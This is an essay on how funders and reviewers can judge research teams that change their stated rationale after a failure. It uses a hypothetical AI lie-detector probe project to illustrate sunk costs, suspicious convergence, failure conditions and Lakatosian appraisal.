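A reviewer can partly judge whether the bad result at month 12 drove the change by asking what the team would have said after a good result, what other teams did after the same bad result, and how carefully the team checked good and bad results. This can't settle the question, because nobody can observe what the team would have done if the result had been different.

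For the first, she can ask each member separately to write the request that the team would have sent if the probe had beaten the baseline. A draft from before month 12 is better, because the members now know the result. Suppose the team would have requested another year because the probe works, but actually requested it because the project trains people. Then the result changed the team's argument but not its decision. This can be legitimate if the team had two good routes all along, but the actual request should then be noticeably less confident than the imagined one.

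Unlike a reviewer, an experimenter can vary the facts. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a study by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002) in which people assessed college applicants. Some applicants had high test scores and mediocre school records, and others had the reverse. Participants who had scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to call test scores more important when a Black applicant had low scores, and school records more important when a Black applicant had a mediocre record. Either standard is defensible, so the bias shows only when the two versions are compared, which is why the imagined request is useful.

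Other teams with the same result can serve as a rough control group, especially if they had less at stake. If five groups found that their probes did no better than a baseline and four stopped, the fifth should be able to explain what it knows that the others don't. The reviewer will have to look for the groups that stopped, since people seldom announce that they have dropped a project.

A single disagreement between teams proves little, however, because honest researchers often draw different conclusions from the same data. Matt Clancy's *One study many results* describes seven teams that examined whether compulsory schooling affects teenage pregnancy. They made many small decisions, such as whether a recorded schooling age of 8 was a real policy or a typo. Depending on such decisions, a team could find that schooling lowered teenage pregnancy, raised it or made no difference.

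Disagreement is more informative when it follows people's preferences. *Why Policy Needs a Research Red Team*, from the American Council on Science and Health, describes an experiment in which 71 teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive and tended to match the teams' own views on immigration. So the reviewer should check whether the groups that wanted to keep working on probes are also the ones that found reasons to.

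Agreement can also mislead. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on selective reporting, compares evidence to coin flips. If one person reports mostly the heads she sees, her reports will differ from everyone else's and you can correct for it. If everyone has the same reason to report heads, comparing their reports won't reveal the bias. For example, five lie-detector teams that all depend on the same funder may well agree that lie detection is promising.

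Finally, the reviewer can check whether the team examined welcome results as closely as unwelcome ones. Did it rerun the experiment as many times after an early success as after the probe failed, and did it look for bugs in both cases? The team compared its probe with a simple baseline, and it should do the same for the training its junior members received. They would have learned something on almost any project, so the baseline is what they would have learned elsewhere.

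Small differences in scrutiny can add up. Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out that a person who is slightly biased on each of many questions can end up far from where an unbiased person would. Suppose a case for continuing rests on five judgements, and the team overstates the odds on each by a factor of 1.3. The combined effect is to multiply the odds by 3.7, which turns a 20% chance into 48%. A reviewer who checks the judgements one at a time might find nothing to object to.

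### Experiments on considering the opposite

A reviewer can also ask the team to argue against its own conclusion. Psychologists call this *considering the opposite* and have tested it since the 1980s, with mixed results.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Their two experiments, with 150 people in all, examined how people judge new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. For evidence, considering the opposite meant people asking themselves whether they would have rated a study's methods the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. A reviewer can ask a team that question almost word for word.

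Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried the method on 60 car mechanics and dealers. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just heard, an effect called *anchoring*. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel, asked what it was worth, and mentioned that he had thought about 2,800 marks, or in other cases 5,000. He told half of the experts that a friend thought his figure was wrong, and asked them what argued against it. Among the experts who were not asked this, those who heard the higher number valued the car at 3,563 marks on average and those who heard the lower one at 2,520, a gap of 1,043. Among those who were asked, the gap was 347 marks.

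In their second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to estimate the chances of political events after hearing a high or a low number, and told some of them to list arguments for one particular side. The estimates moved towards the side the students had argued for, and the effect of the number they had heard did not change significantly. So listing arguments may work by pushing people in one direction, which helps only if they were leaning too far in the other. The researchers accept that the exercise can distort a judgement that was already accurate.

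The experiment closest to the lie-detector team's situation is in Siebert and Siebert (2023), *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. They had 366 people read about a study which found that firefighters who take risks do better at their jobs, and then revealed that they had invented the study. The belief partly survived in 251 people. Siebert and Siebert split these people into four groups and measured their opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that risk-taking makes no difference.

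| Group | Before reading | After reading | After the retraction | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view | 4.01 | 5.70 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read three arguments for the opposite view | 3.99 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
| Learned about the bias | 3.97 | 5.83 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Did an unrelated task | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

People moved less than halfway back to where they had started after writing their own counterarguments, but all the way back after reading somebody else's. The ready-made arguments may have been more persuasive, but that is a reason for a reviewer to supply them.

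The minds of professionals working on a complicated case may be harder to change. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) gave 293 current and future German police officers the details of a real murder for which a Dutch court had convicted an innocent man. The officers formed a first view and then received evidence that largely cleared him. Some had to list how the evidence contradicted their view, and others how it supported their view. These tasks made no difference to how guilty they thought he was, with average ratings between 42 and 45 out of 100 in every condition.

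The officers who had looked for contradictions did propose more next steps that would test their assumptions. But this effect disappeared when Lenz and colleagues counted only participants who had followed the instructions. Also, two coders agreed on how to classify a step only 56% of the time.

Other experiments suggest that the details of the exercise matter:

- In *Overcoming resistance to belief revision and correction of misinformation beliefs*, people who first imagined how things might have been otherwise changed their minds about nuclear power more when they then read evidence against their view. The shift was 82% larger than other people's in one experiment and 48% larger in another. This favours doing the exercise before the result comes in.
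- *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* reports three experiments with 2,734 people in total. Arguing for the other side changed people's attitudes less when they also put themselves in the shoes of someone who held that view. A reviewer should therefore ask for arguments against the project, and not ask the team to imagine being one of its critics.
- *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* raises the possibility that people who consider an alternative just split the difference between the two views. If so, a team that drops from 90% to 60% may have become more moderate without having weighed anything.

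For the lie-detector team, the reviewer would do best to write her own case for stopping the project. She might argue that the junior members could learn as much on a project whose method works, and that the team hasn't compared them with anyone. Then she can ask each member for a new estimate and a plan for the next three months. If the plan includes finding out how people trained elsewhere have done, the team is at least willing to learn that it is wrong about training.

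## Ask whether the new route would have justified starting the work

Suppose the lie-detector team presents good evidence that its junior members have learned a great deal and that people in other groups now use their work. Training is a real benefit in that case, and the evidence may well be what persuaded the team. But the reviewer still has to decide whether the benefit is large enough to justify the funding.

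### The start test

In the *start test*, the reviewer judges whether the new route alone would have justified starting the project. They can imagine the application from month 0 with every other benefit deleted. Few funders would have approved a request for 8 person-years of lie detection research that promised only that some researchers would be better trained at the end, whether or not anyone could detect a lie.

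Many revised projects fail this test because of how people write applications. A proposal usually has one main benefit, which the funder is paying for, and several smaller ones that add almost nothing to the cost. When the main route fails, the team justifies the whole project by one of the smaller benefits, which nobody expected to cover the cost. Almost any research project trains people, for example, so if training were enough to justify lie-detection research that fails to detect lies, it would be enough to justify nearly any project.

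The reviewer should use today's estimate of the benefit, because the original one may be out of date. If several large laboratories have opened safety teams since month 0 and can't find staff, trained researchers are worth more than they were, and a project that wasn't justified as training then might be justified now.

### Money already spent

The start test has a serious flaw. It counts all the resources the project needs, although the team has already used half of them and can't get that half back. The team also now has code, skills and recordings of activations that it lacked in month 0. So the team can be right to finish the project even if the new route wouldn't have justified starting it.

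Economists call money or time that nobody can recover a *sunk cost*. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer stated the usual rule in 1985: "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". The UK Treasury gives officials the same rule in *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, but also tells them to consider other uses for things they have already paid for, such as selling them. The lie-detector team has paid for its data and computing time, but if another group could make good use of them, continuing to use them has a cost.

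The *continuation test* is whether the new route justifies the remaining work, given what already exists. *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* (Doody, 2020) has an example that makes the test easier to apply. You paid $100 for an opera ticket and, on the night, would rather stay at home. If you had found the ticket in the street, you would stay at home. If you go anyway, the $100 is influencing you. The lie-detector team can imagine that it found the project half-finished, with the code, the recordings and two partly trained colleagues, and ask whether it would now spend 4 person-years finishing it.

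The comparison has to keep everything else the same. Suppose you still want to see the opera, but without your ticket you would have to pay $1,000 at the door, which is more than it is worth to you. You would go with the ticket and stay home without it. Doody points out that this isn't a mistake, because the ticket has made going cheaper. Similarly, a team whose past work has made the new route easier can fail the start test, pass the continuation test and still be consistent.

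Doody also tries to explain why sunk costs tempt people only in some cases. Someone who rents a raincoat for a camping trip feels no urge to wear it if the week is sunny, but someone with an opera ticket often feels she ought to go even when she no longer wants to. Doody's hypothesis is that people carry on when doing so lets them tell a flattering and plausible story about their past choices. Going to the opera can hide that buying the ticket turned out badly, because nobody else knows whether she felt like going, whereas everyone can see that it isn't raining.

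A revised theory of change can be such a story. When a probe visibly fails to beat a baseline, the team can say it cared about training all along, and hardly anyone can check. Doody argues that wanting to tell such stories is not always irrational, because people depend on others seeing them as good teammates. But Doody also notes that a person can choose rationally at every step and still end up worse off than if they had chosen differently. The wish to be seen as good teammates may give the team a reason to continue, but it doesn't justify further funding. The funder can make stopping easier by telling teams that she doesn't hold failed projects against them.

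Past spending can also matter for legitimate reasons. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it can carry information, affect someone's reputation, or leave too little money or time for anything else. For instance, good teams may stop applying to a funder known for abandoning projects halfway. These all affect what happens next, so they belong in the continuation test.

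An economics paper, *Mnemonomics*, adds a reason to do with memory. Someone who has forgotten why she began a project can infer from the size of her investment that she probably had good reasons. In the paper's experiment, participants were normally less eager to finish a project when they had already spent a lot on it, but the effect reversed when the experimenters limited what participants could remember. The lie-detector team doesn't need to infer its reasons, because they are in the grant application, and nearly all of them concern a probe that doesn't work.

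### The arithmetic for the lie-detector team

Let one *unit* be the value a funder requires for each person-year she pays for, usually about what the money could achieve elsewhere. Suppose training is worth 6 units if the team finishes the project, allowing for the chance that it disappoints, and nothing if the team stops now.

The reviewer should also consider a third option, in which the team spends the same 4 person-years on a programme designed for training. It could take on more junior people, choose problems for their teaching value, and drop the experiments that have none. Suppose this programme would be worth 10 units.

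| Question | Person-years | Units of value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would training alone have justified starting the project? | 8 | 6 | No |
| Does training justify finishing it? | 4 | 6 | Yes, with 2 units to spare |
| Would a purpose-built training programme be better still? | 4 | 10 | Yes, by 4 units |

So if the team's goal really is training, it should stop working on the probe. People who cared mainly about training would be pleased to do much more of it. If the team resists, the reviewer should find out why, because the team may still be attached to the probe.

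The assumption that training is worth nothing if the team stops now was generous, because the junior members will keep what they learned in the first year either way. If 3 of the 6 units already exist, finishing adds only 3 units for 4 person-years, and the project fails the continuation test as well. A reviewer who ignores the effort already spent must also ignore the benefits already secured. It is easy to count those benefits by mistake, because a team will naturally describe everything the project has done for its trainees.

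The figure of 10 units may also be too high, because it assumes that people who are good at building probes can run a good training programme. They may never have supervised more than one student at a time. If their programme would be worth only 5 units, they should finish the probe project, which is worth 6. Preparation time could change the answer too. The programme produces 10 units over 4 person-years, or 2.5 per person-year, so if setting it up took more than 1.6 of those person-years, the remaining training would be worth less than 6 units.

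But the funder has more options than the team. She could give the 4 person-years to a group that already trains researchers well and offer the junior members places there. If that group would produce 10 units, she should prefer it, even if the lie-detector team would run a programme badly. Finishing the probe might then be the team's best option but a poor use of the funder's money.

These numbers are guesses, and estimates for a real project would be little better. A gap of 4 units probably justifies a change of plan, but a gap of half a unit would not, since the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that and changing plans is disruptive.

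### Why one project is seldom best for two aims

The team might reply that no programme could do better, because finishing the probe happens to be the best training available. Gregory Lewis explained in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016) why claims like this deserve suspicion. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

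Lewis's argument is statistical and can be shown on a chart. Each project is a dot, placed further right the better it serves aim A and higher the better it serves aim B. If the aims are unrelated, the dots form a shapeless cloud. If they are perfectly correlated, the dots form a line and the same project comes first on both. Most pairs of aims lie between these extremes, and the dots form an ellipse. Because an ellipse has rounded ends, the dot furthest to the right is usually not the highest.

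Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, had already given some everyday examples. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of taller American men don't play in the NBA. Lewis also notes that the speed of a baseball pitch as it leaves the hand is closely related to its speed as it reaches the batter, but the pitch that leaves the hand fastest is not the one that reaches the batter fastest.

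One reason is chance. Only one project is the best for A, but many others are nearly as good, and one of them will probably do better on the other things that success at B depends on. Trade-offs are another reason. In the general population, people who run fast also tend to throw far, but elite athletes train for one at the expense of the other.

Suppose 100 projects have scores on A and B that follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. The best project for A will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on A, and we should expect it to be about half as far above average on B. That would make it better for B than almost 90% of the projects, but the chance that it is the best for B is only about one in ten.

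Lewis agrees that what is best for one aim will often be pretty good for another, so a lie-detection project could plausibly provide fairly good training too. But to justify continuing work on the probe, the team needs the more suspicious claim that nothing else would provide better training for the same money.

Lewis also noticed that people who adopt a new aim often don't change what they do. Some supporters of animal charities came to believe that the distant future matters most, and then argued that helping animals now was the best way to improve it. They should then have looked for the kinds of animal charity with the best long-term effects, but they usually kept recommending the same ones. A reviewer can compare the lie-detector team's second-year plan with the old one. If training is now the point, she would expect different experiments, more time for supervision and perhaps more trainees.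 If only the introduction has changed, the team probably isn't using the new aim to plan its work.

Some teams will say that it is too hard to know what makes a good training programme, so they may as well continue with their project. Lewis thinks people often stop thinking too early at this point. The benefits of a direct approach may be speculative, but so are the side benefits of the existing project, and someone should compare the two.

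### Innocent explanations

One project can be best for two aims. Lewis lists three conditions that make this less surprising:

- There are few options. With only two projects and the same correlation of 0.5, the better one for A is also the better one for B two times in three.
- The aims are closely related. The best runner over 100 metres may well be the best over 200, but would be much less likely to throw the discus furthest.
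- A few options are enormously better than the rest, so that one may be far enough ahead to win on both counts.

*Why the tails (sometimes) don’t come apart* discusses people who seem to defy the statistics, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger, who was a champion bodybuilder, a property millionaire, a film star and a state governor. Despite his example, it would be unwise to expect the next champion bodybuilder to be as successful in other fields.

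Several readers of Lewis's essay suggested other explanations. One recalled an argument that many advantages of a vegan diet have a single cause, which is that animals evolved to avoid being eaten, not to turn plants into food efficiently. Raising them for food therefore takes more land, causes more emissions and makes them suffer. It isn't surprising to find several benefits together when they have the same cause. The lie-detector team might say that it has an exceptional supervisor who improves both the research and the training. This could be true, but the supervisor would presumably improve a purpose-built programme too.

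Another reader pointed out that a broad category can contain the best option for each of several aims, even if no single option is best for all of them. Lewis accepted this, though he still thought it surprising when a small category kept coming first on unrelated measures. Similarly, the best training project in the field might well involve lie detection, but it would not have to be this team's project.

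The head of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages giving to charity, offered a more sympathetic account of people like Oliver. People often asked her to defend global poverty as the most important cause, although she was deeply uncertain that it was. Someone in that position may just be presenting the best case for her side. She added that people who frequently do this can come to believe the case they make. A project leader answering a funder's question is in much the same position, so the reviewer should ask separately what the leader thinks is true.

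Another reader suggested that an honest Oliver ought to sound surprised. It would be remarkable if donating to the opera maximised human welfare, and anyone who had discovered that it did would probably say so. If the lie-detector team can explain why its failed probe project turned out to be unusually good training, it has at least noticed that the claim needs explaining.

Oliver might also say that people who work in opera know things about it that outsiders don't. Lewis suggests comparing people who met the two ideas in different orders. If those who began with opera tend to think it is the best way to improve human welfare, and those who began with human welfare don't, at least one group is probably biased. A reviewer could ask people who run training programmes whether they would choose a lie-detection project for their trainees.

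On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* applied its argument to the forum itself. The founder had created the forum partly to persuade people to fund research on safe AI, and much of the reasoning there seemed to lead to that conclusion wherever it began. The reader found this suspicious without necessarily disagreeing with the conclusion, and a reply added that suspicious doesn't mean wrong. The lie-detector team's claim may likewise be right, but it is suspicious enough that the team should compare its project with the alternatives.

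### What the team is best placed to do

Teams that change course sometimes say they looked for the work they were best placed to do, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did. They are appealing to *comparative advantage*, an idea from trade economics. A team has a comparative advantage in a job if it would give up less other useful work to do that job than somebody else would.

Suppose the field needs 8 new test models for lie detectors and as many trained researchers as it can get. In a year, the small lie-detector team could build 8 models or train 4 people, while a large laboratory could build 10 models or train 20 people. If the laboratory builds the 8 models, that takes four-fifths of its year, and it can train only 4 people in the rest. The small team trains another 4, for a total of 8. If the small team builds the models instead, the laboratory can train 20. So the small team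 should build the models, even though the laboratory is better at both tasks.

In this example, somebody decided what the field needs before asking who should do it, and then considered everyone who could. Under those conditions, "what is this team best placed to do?" is a good question. The answer can even be a reason to choose a team that no longer has its original purpose, because skills are useful however people acquired them.

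The question is much less useful when only the team is fixed. Every team is better placed to do some things than others, so the question always has an answer, even if nothing the team could do is worth its cost. Four people who know only about probes may be best placed to run another probe study, but if the study is worth 2 units and takes 4 person-years, their comparative advantage doesn't make it a good use of money.

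A reviewer can check for this by asking where each member would go if the team dissolved and what they would achieve there. If two would do more good at the large laboratory, the team is not the best arrangement of these people, however well they work together. She should also ask how the comparison will look next year. Every year spent on probes makes the members better at probes and leaves their other skills further behind. Unless they count the long-term benefit of learning something else, they will probably always conclude that they should stay.

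### After the team passes the continuation test

If the project passes the continuation test and nobody can find a better use for the resources, the team should finish it. The final report should still record that training returned 6 units for 8 person-years. Neither the decision to finish nor that return shows whether the original decision was right. The original bet was on a probe, and a reviewer should judge it by what the team and its funder knew, or could easily have found out, in month 0.

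The team also can't use this result to request another grant on the same terms. A second 8-person-year project would be a new start, which 6 units of training would not justify. If the existing tools reduced the work to 5 person-years, the new project might be justified, but the team would have to show that the tools really saved that much work and that a purpose-built programme would not do better.

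A funder who looks only at remaining costs is also easy to exploit. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. By the time they protested, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody would stop the work. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, and it is irrational as an argument from past spending. But the plan could also work on a rational funder, because a nearly finished plant may be worth finishing.

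A research team can do the same without intending to. It promises 9 units for 8 person-years, uses 4 of them, and then reports that 5 units would be more realistic. Finishing still makes sense, because the remaining 4 person-years would produce 5 units, so the funder ends up funding 8 person-years of work for 5 units. She may be right to do so once, but when the team next promises 9 units for 8 person-years, she should remember that it delivered 5 last time.

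## Ask what outcome would count as failure, and put the revision on record

Anyone could check whether the lie-detector team's first theory of change had failed by comparing the probe with a baseline. The new theory has no such test yet. Whatever happens in the second year, the junior members will have learned something, and the team will be able to report that the training went well. So before a funder pays for the new route, she should agree with the team on a *failure condition*, an observable result, with a date, that the team would accept as showing that the new route has failed too.

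According to Lakatos's *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), Karl Popper thought intellectual honesty meant "specifying precisely the conditions under which one is willing to give up one's position".

### What a failure condition contains

A usable failure condition has five parts: an observable result, a threshold, a date, a person who judges, and a consequence. If one is missing, the team can usually argue later that it hasn't failed. Without a date, for example, it can keep saying that it needs more time.

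Suppose the team now plans to take on ten visiting students in its second year, at their universities' expense, and twenty suitable people apply.

| Part | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Observable result | Trainees contribute to the field | The number who spend at least half their working time on AI safety research |
| Threshold | A meaningful number | At least three more of the ten trainees than of ten similar applicants |
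| Date | In the coming years | Month 48, two years after the project ends |
| Judge | The team | A named researcher at another institution, who puts the same question to all twenty people |
| Consequence | The team reflects on the lessons | The team publishes the count and, if it missed the threshold, never again uses training to justify a lie-detection project |

The comparison group matters because people who apply for such a placement are already keen, and several would go into safety research anyway. The fairest way to form the group is to draw the ten trainees by lot from the twenty applicants. Those who aren't drawn may well train somewhere else, which is fine because the right baseline is what people would have learned elsewhere. The draw also protects the team from bad luck such as a hiring freeze, which would affect both groups. If the team picks the best ten instead, some of the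 difference between the groups will be due to that selection.

The threshold is three extra safety researchers because the training must be worth at least 4 units to cover the remaining 4 person-years. The team valued the training at 6 units. If they expect it to produce four extra researchers, each is worth 1.5 units, so two would be worth only 3 units and three would be worth 4.5.

The result can still be misleading by chance. Suppose 30% of such applicants do safety research without the training and 70% do it with the training. Then a programme that works will reach the threshold about 77% of the time, and one that makes no difference will reach it about 11% of the time. Missing the threshold is therefore about four times as likely if the training doesn't work. That is a good reason not to fund the same programme again, but it isn't proof, since a working programme would miss almost one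 time in four.

With fewer people, the test is much weaker. If the team counted only its two junior members, compared them with two other people, and required one extra researcher, a working programme would pass 65% of the time and a useless one would pass 29% of the time.

The team will have spent the money by month 48, so the funder also needs a check early enough to affect the grant. In month 18 an outside researcher could give each student a small research problem to attempt without help. If fewer than six of the ten produce competent work, the team stops and returns the remaining money. This is a *proxy task*, a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can test yet. Google DeepMind's interpretability team now uses such tasks to track its work. A proxy can mislead, because students might solve the problem and then leave the field. The funder should use the month 18 result to decide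 whether to continue this grant, and the month 48 result to help decide on the next one.

A team can also choose a test it is sure to pass. The funder can guard against this by asking each member how likely the team is to pass. If they all answer 95%, she will learn very little from a pass and should ask for a harder test.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

A failure condition is checked later, but a reviewer also has to judge the revision when she receives it. Imre Lakatos faced a similar problem with scientific theories. He pointed out that good scientists often keep a theory after its predictions fail, although Popper held that they should reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, and that Lakatos thought they were right to keep the theory until Einstein offered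 a better one.

Lakatos therefore judged whole *research programmes*. A programme is a series of theories that share a *hard core* of central claims. To get predictions from the core, scientists need further assumptions, such as the number of planets and their masses. When a prediction fails, they keep the core and change one of these assumptions. Since every programme does this, we learn little from seeing that scientists changed something to save the core, so Lakatos asked what the change achieved.

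A change is *theoretically progressive* if the new version of the theory predicts something unexpected that the old version didn't. It is *empirically progressive* if some of these new predictions come true. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes are both, and *degenerating* otherwise. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate when and where a comet would return, and decades later it did. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, but it happened in Russia. Marxists explained this, but Lakatos thought they made up all such explanations after the event and that the theory never successfully predicted anything surprising.

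Lakatos also warned against resolving a contradiction by reinterpreting words so that the theory claims less. A project that changes "developers will use the probe" to "developers will be aware of the probe" has kept its claim only by weakening it.

For a research project, the hard core is the conviction that this team's work is worth doing, and the routes are the assumptions around it. When the team changes its route, the reviewer can ask: *what does the new route lead us to expect that we would not have expected anyway, and has any of it happened?*

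"Seven of the ten students will be doing safety research in two years, compared with three of ten similar applicants" is a prediction that would test a revised theory of change. "The students will learn about probes" would not, because everyone already expects that. Something that has already happened can also be a test if nobody used it to devise the theory, as Lakatos came to accept.

The question sets a high standard, and a route that predicts nothing new may still be a good one. Lakatos gave credit only for novel predictions, but Douglas and Magnus report that later defenders of prediction largely agree that explaining known facts also gives a theory some support. The reviewer has less reason to believe in such a route, though, and no way to find out if it is wrong.

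### The missing time limit

A reviewer who uses Lakatos's contrast still doesn't know how long to wait. The reviewer can see at once whether a revised theory predicts something new, but finding out whether the prediction is true "may take an indefinite time", as Lakatos admitted. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the earth goes round the sun, which implies that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Astronomers first detected this shift in 1838. A funder who required that evidence within a five-year grant would have dropped a correct theory.

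A degenerating programme can also recover. In 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, Urbach argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn showed that people were scoring far higher than their parents and grandparents had, a rise too large for heredity to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the episode an own goal for Lakatos's method.

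Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, turned this into a dilemma. If funders cut off degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If they don't, calling a programme degenerating has no effect. Lakatos replied that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or funders. He said people could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they openly admitted its failures. The encyclopedia entry treats the dilemma as unsolved.

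A funder can avoid much of this difficulty because her question is easier. She only has to decide whether to pay for another year of a route, not whether it could ever work, and she can come back if somebody later gets a good result. Lakatos held that scientists can't count a theory as falsified until they have a better one, but a funder needs only another use for her money, which she can nearly always find. The date in a failure condition is therefore a budget decision, and she shouldn't present it as a discovery about the route.

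Feyerabend's objection is strongest in a small field. If one or two funders pay for nearly everything and apply the same deadline, nobody will be left to revive a route they drop. Such funders have good reason to keep a small part of their budget for routes that currently look unpromising.

Lakatos's condition for persisting is also a fair rule for teams. Under it, the lie-detector team can keep believing in its probe, and might even be right, but it must acknowledge the month 12 result when it asks for money.

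A rich team can make a weak theory of change look progressive. Lakatos concedes in the full version of his essay, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, that a brilliant school of scholars might push any fantastic programme ahead if a rich society paid for a few well-planned tests. If a large laboratory reports that one of its predictions came true, a reviewer should ask how many others it tested and how much all the tests cost.

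### Research whose benefits nobody can specify

Failure conditions fit basic research badly. A team trying to understand something for the first time may not know what the understanding will be good for, and so may have no benefit to measure. Richard Ngo made this kind of argument when he compared interpretability with the early study of electricity.

In the 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which then worked on AI alignment theory, took a similar position on its own research. According to Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), Nate Soares described the institute's research in 2015 as guided by the question of what its researchers still couldn't solve even if the challenge were far simpler. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, published a piece in which a character speaking for him repeatedly told people not to draw direct links from the research to its applications.

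Ngo adds a reason to think that demanding such links can do harm. The future could go in many ways, so a researcher can nearly always find one in which a favourite line of work matters. A funder who insists on a story about benefits may therefore get rationalizations from people who would otherwise have said honestly that they were curious.

But a blanket exemption would protect every project, as Charbel-Raphaël pointed out when he replied that Ngo's argument proves too much. In month 13, the lie-detector team could just as easily have said it was really doing basic research into how models represent beliefs. If that claim were enough to settle the matter, no result could count against the project.

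A reasonable compromise is to judge the intermediate results within a fixed period and leave the eventual benefits open. The team has to say what it expects to understand by a certain date and how an outsider could tell whether it has succeeded, but it doesn't have to say what that understanding will be useful for.

Paul Christiano comes close to this in *Returning to ARC* (2026), about his decision to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) again. ARC wants to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour well enough to predict that behaviour without running the network. At present, someone who wants to know how often a model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem has to run it and count its successes. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. But he calls the bet "specific and falsifiable", and thinks that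 if it fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

That sets a period, but not a threshold or a judge. A funder could ask for both, because ARC has a testable conjecture. ARC conjectures that, with more computing power, its predictions will improve faster than those of the best method that relies on running the network. The funder and ARC might agree on a set of small networks and a date 12 months away. If ARC's predictions by then are no better than those from spending the same computing power on running the networks, the approach has missed the threshold. The result would show whether the work is advancing, though not whether ARC will ever make AI safer.

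Such a test can be very informative even when the project is unlikely to reach its final goal. Suppose that 10 of 100 projects like this one would eventually succeed, and that 9 of those 10 would pass the 12-month test, along with 27 of the other 90. Passing then raises a project's estimated chance of success from 10% to 25%, since 9 of the 36 that pass would succeed, and failing lowers it to less than 2%, since only 1 of the 64 that fail would. These pass rates are invented, but a team should be able to estimate its own.

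A drawback of this compromise is that some projects will miss the date even though they would have succeeded later, as Copernicus's theory would have. The compromise also works only if the chosen intermediate results could fail to happen. "We will publish three papers" is a poor choice, because a team can publish three papers about almost anything.

### Publishing the cruxes behind a decision

Failure conditions apply to projects, but people also make decisions that no grant covers, such as which organisation to join or which approach to support. In *What just happened?*, which is mostly a criticism of the past decade of alignment research, Ngo proposes that people making complicated decisions publish their *cruxes*, the beliefs that would change the decision if they turned out to be false. Others should then expect them either to acknowledge that a crux has turned out false or to say publicly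 that they now rest the decision on different ones.

Ngo wants individuals to do this in their own names, because group statements tend to leave no one accountable. His main example is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Ngo writes that Amodei intended Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities. He argues that if Amodei had said so publicly, employees and outside researchers could have responded much more easily when the company began to advance the frontier.

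Ngo also argues that research is robustly valuable to the extent that it aims at deep scientific understanding and its researchers have high integrity. Even readers who disagree with this standard can check whether he keeps to it or explains why he changed it.

The proposal's main strength is that it lets people change their minds, as long as they announce the new crux instead of quietly swapping it in. But a crux is weaker than a failure condition. Ngo's standard has no date, threshold or judge, so two people could argue for years about whether some piece of research aims at deep understanding. A team should turn its cruxes into observations wherever it can. For example, the count of twenty applicants in month 48 is a way to test the crux "Our students would not have gone into safety research without us."

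Publishing cruxes can also hurt a team. One commenter on the post, from a small research group, objected that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. His group had noticed several ways to make language models more capable, kept quiet about them and worked on something else, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He thought that when incentives are this strong, most people come to believe the rewarding choice is harmless, and that intelligence only helps them justify it better. If he is right, a funder can't rely on integrity alone to get teams to admit failure. She has to make sure that teams that report a missed condition fare better with her than teams that hide it.

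### What psychologists have learned about reporting changes

Psychologists have tried something like this on a large scale. In *preregistration*, researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect or analyse the data, so that readers can tell what was planned from what was added later. But plans change, and researchers often don't disclose every change. Claesen and colleagues examined 27 preregistered studies from one journal in *Comparing dream to reality* (2021). In 25 of them the researchers had departed from the plan, and only one study disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that in 28% of its sample the researchers had either kept to the plan or disclosed all their changes.

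These figures don't show that the researchers cheated. Claesen and colleagues stress that following a bad plan exactly makes a study worse. When asked why they hadn't disclosed a change, researchers said a reviewer had suggested it, they had made an honest mistake, or it seemed too unimportant to mention.

In *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (2024), Lakens argues that a deviation can make a test more or less severe, and can make the conclusion more valid. He lists five situations that may call for one: unforeseen events, errors in the plan, missing information, violations of untested assumptions, and the discovery that a supporting hypothesis is false. A team working on a lie detector would be in the last situation if it found that its test models didn't believe the opposite of what they said, and it would have good reason to change course openly.

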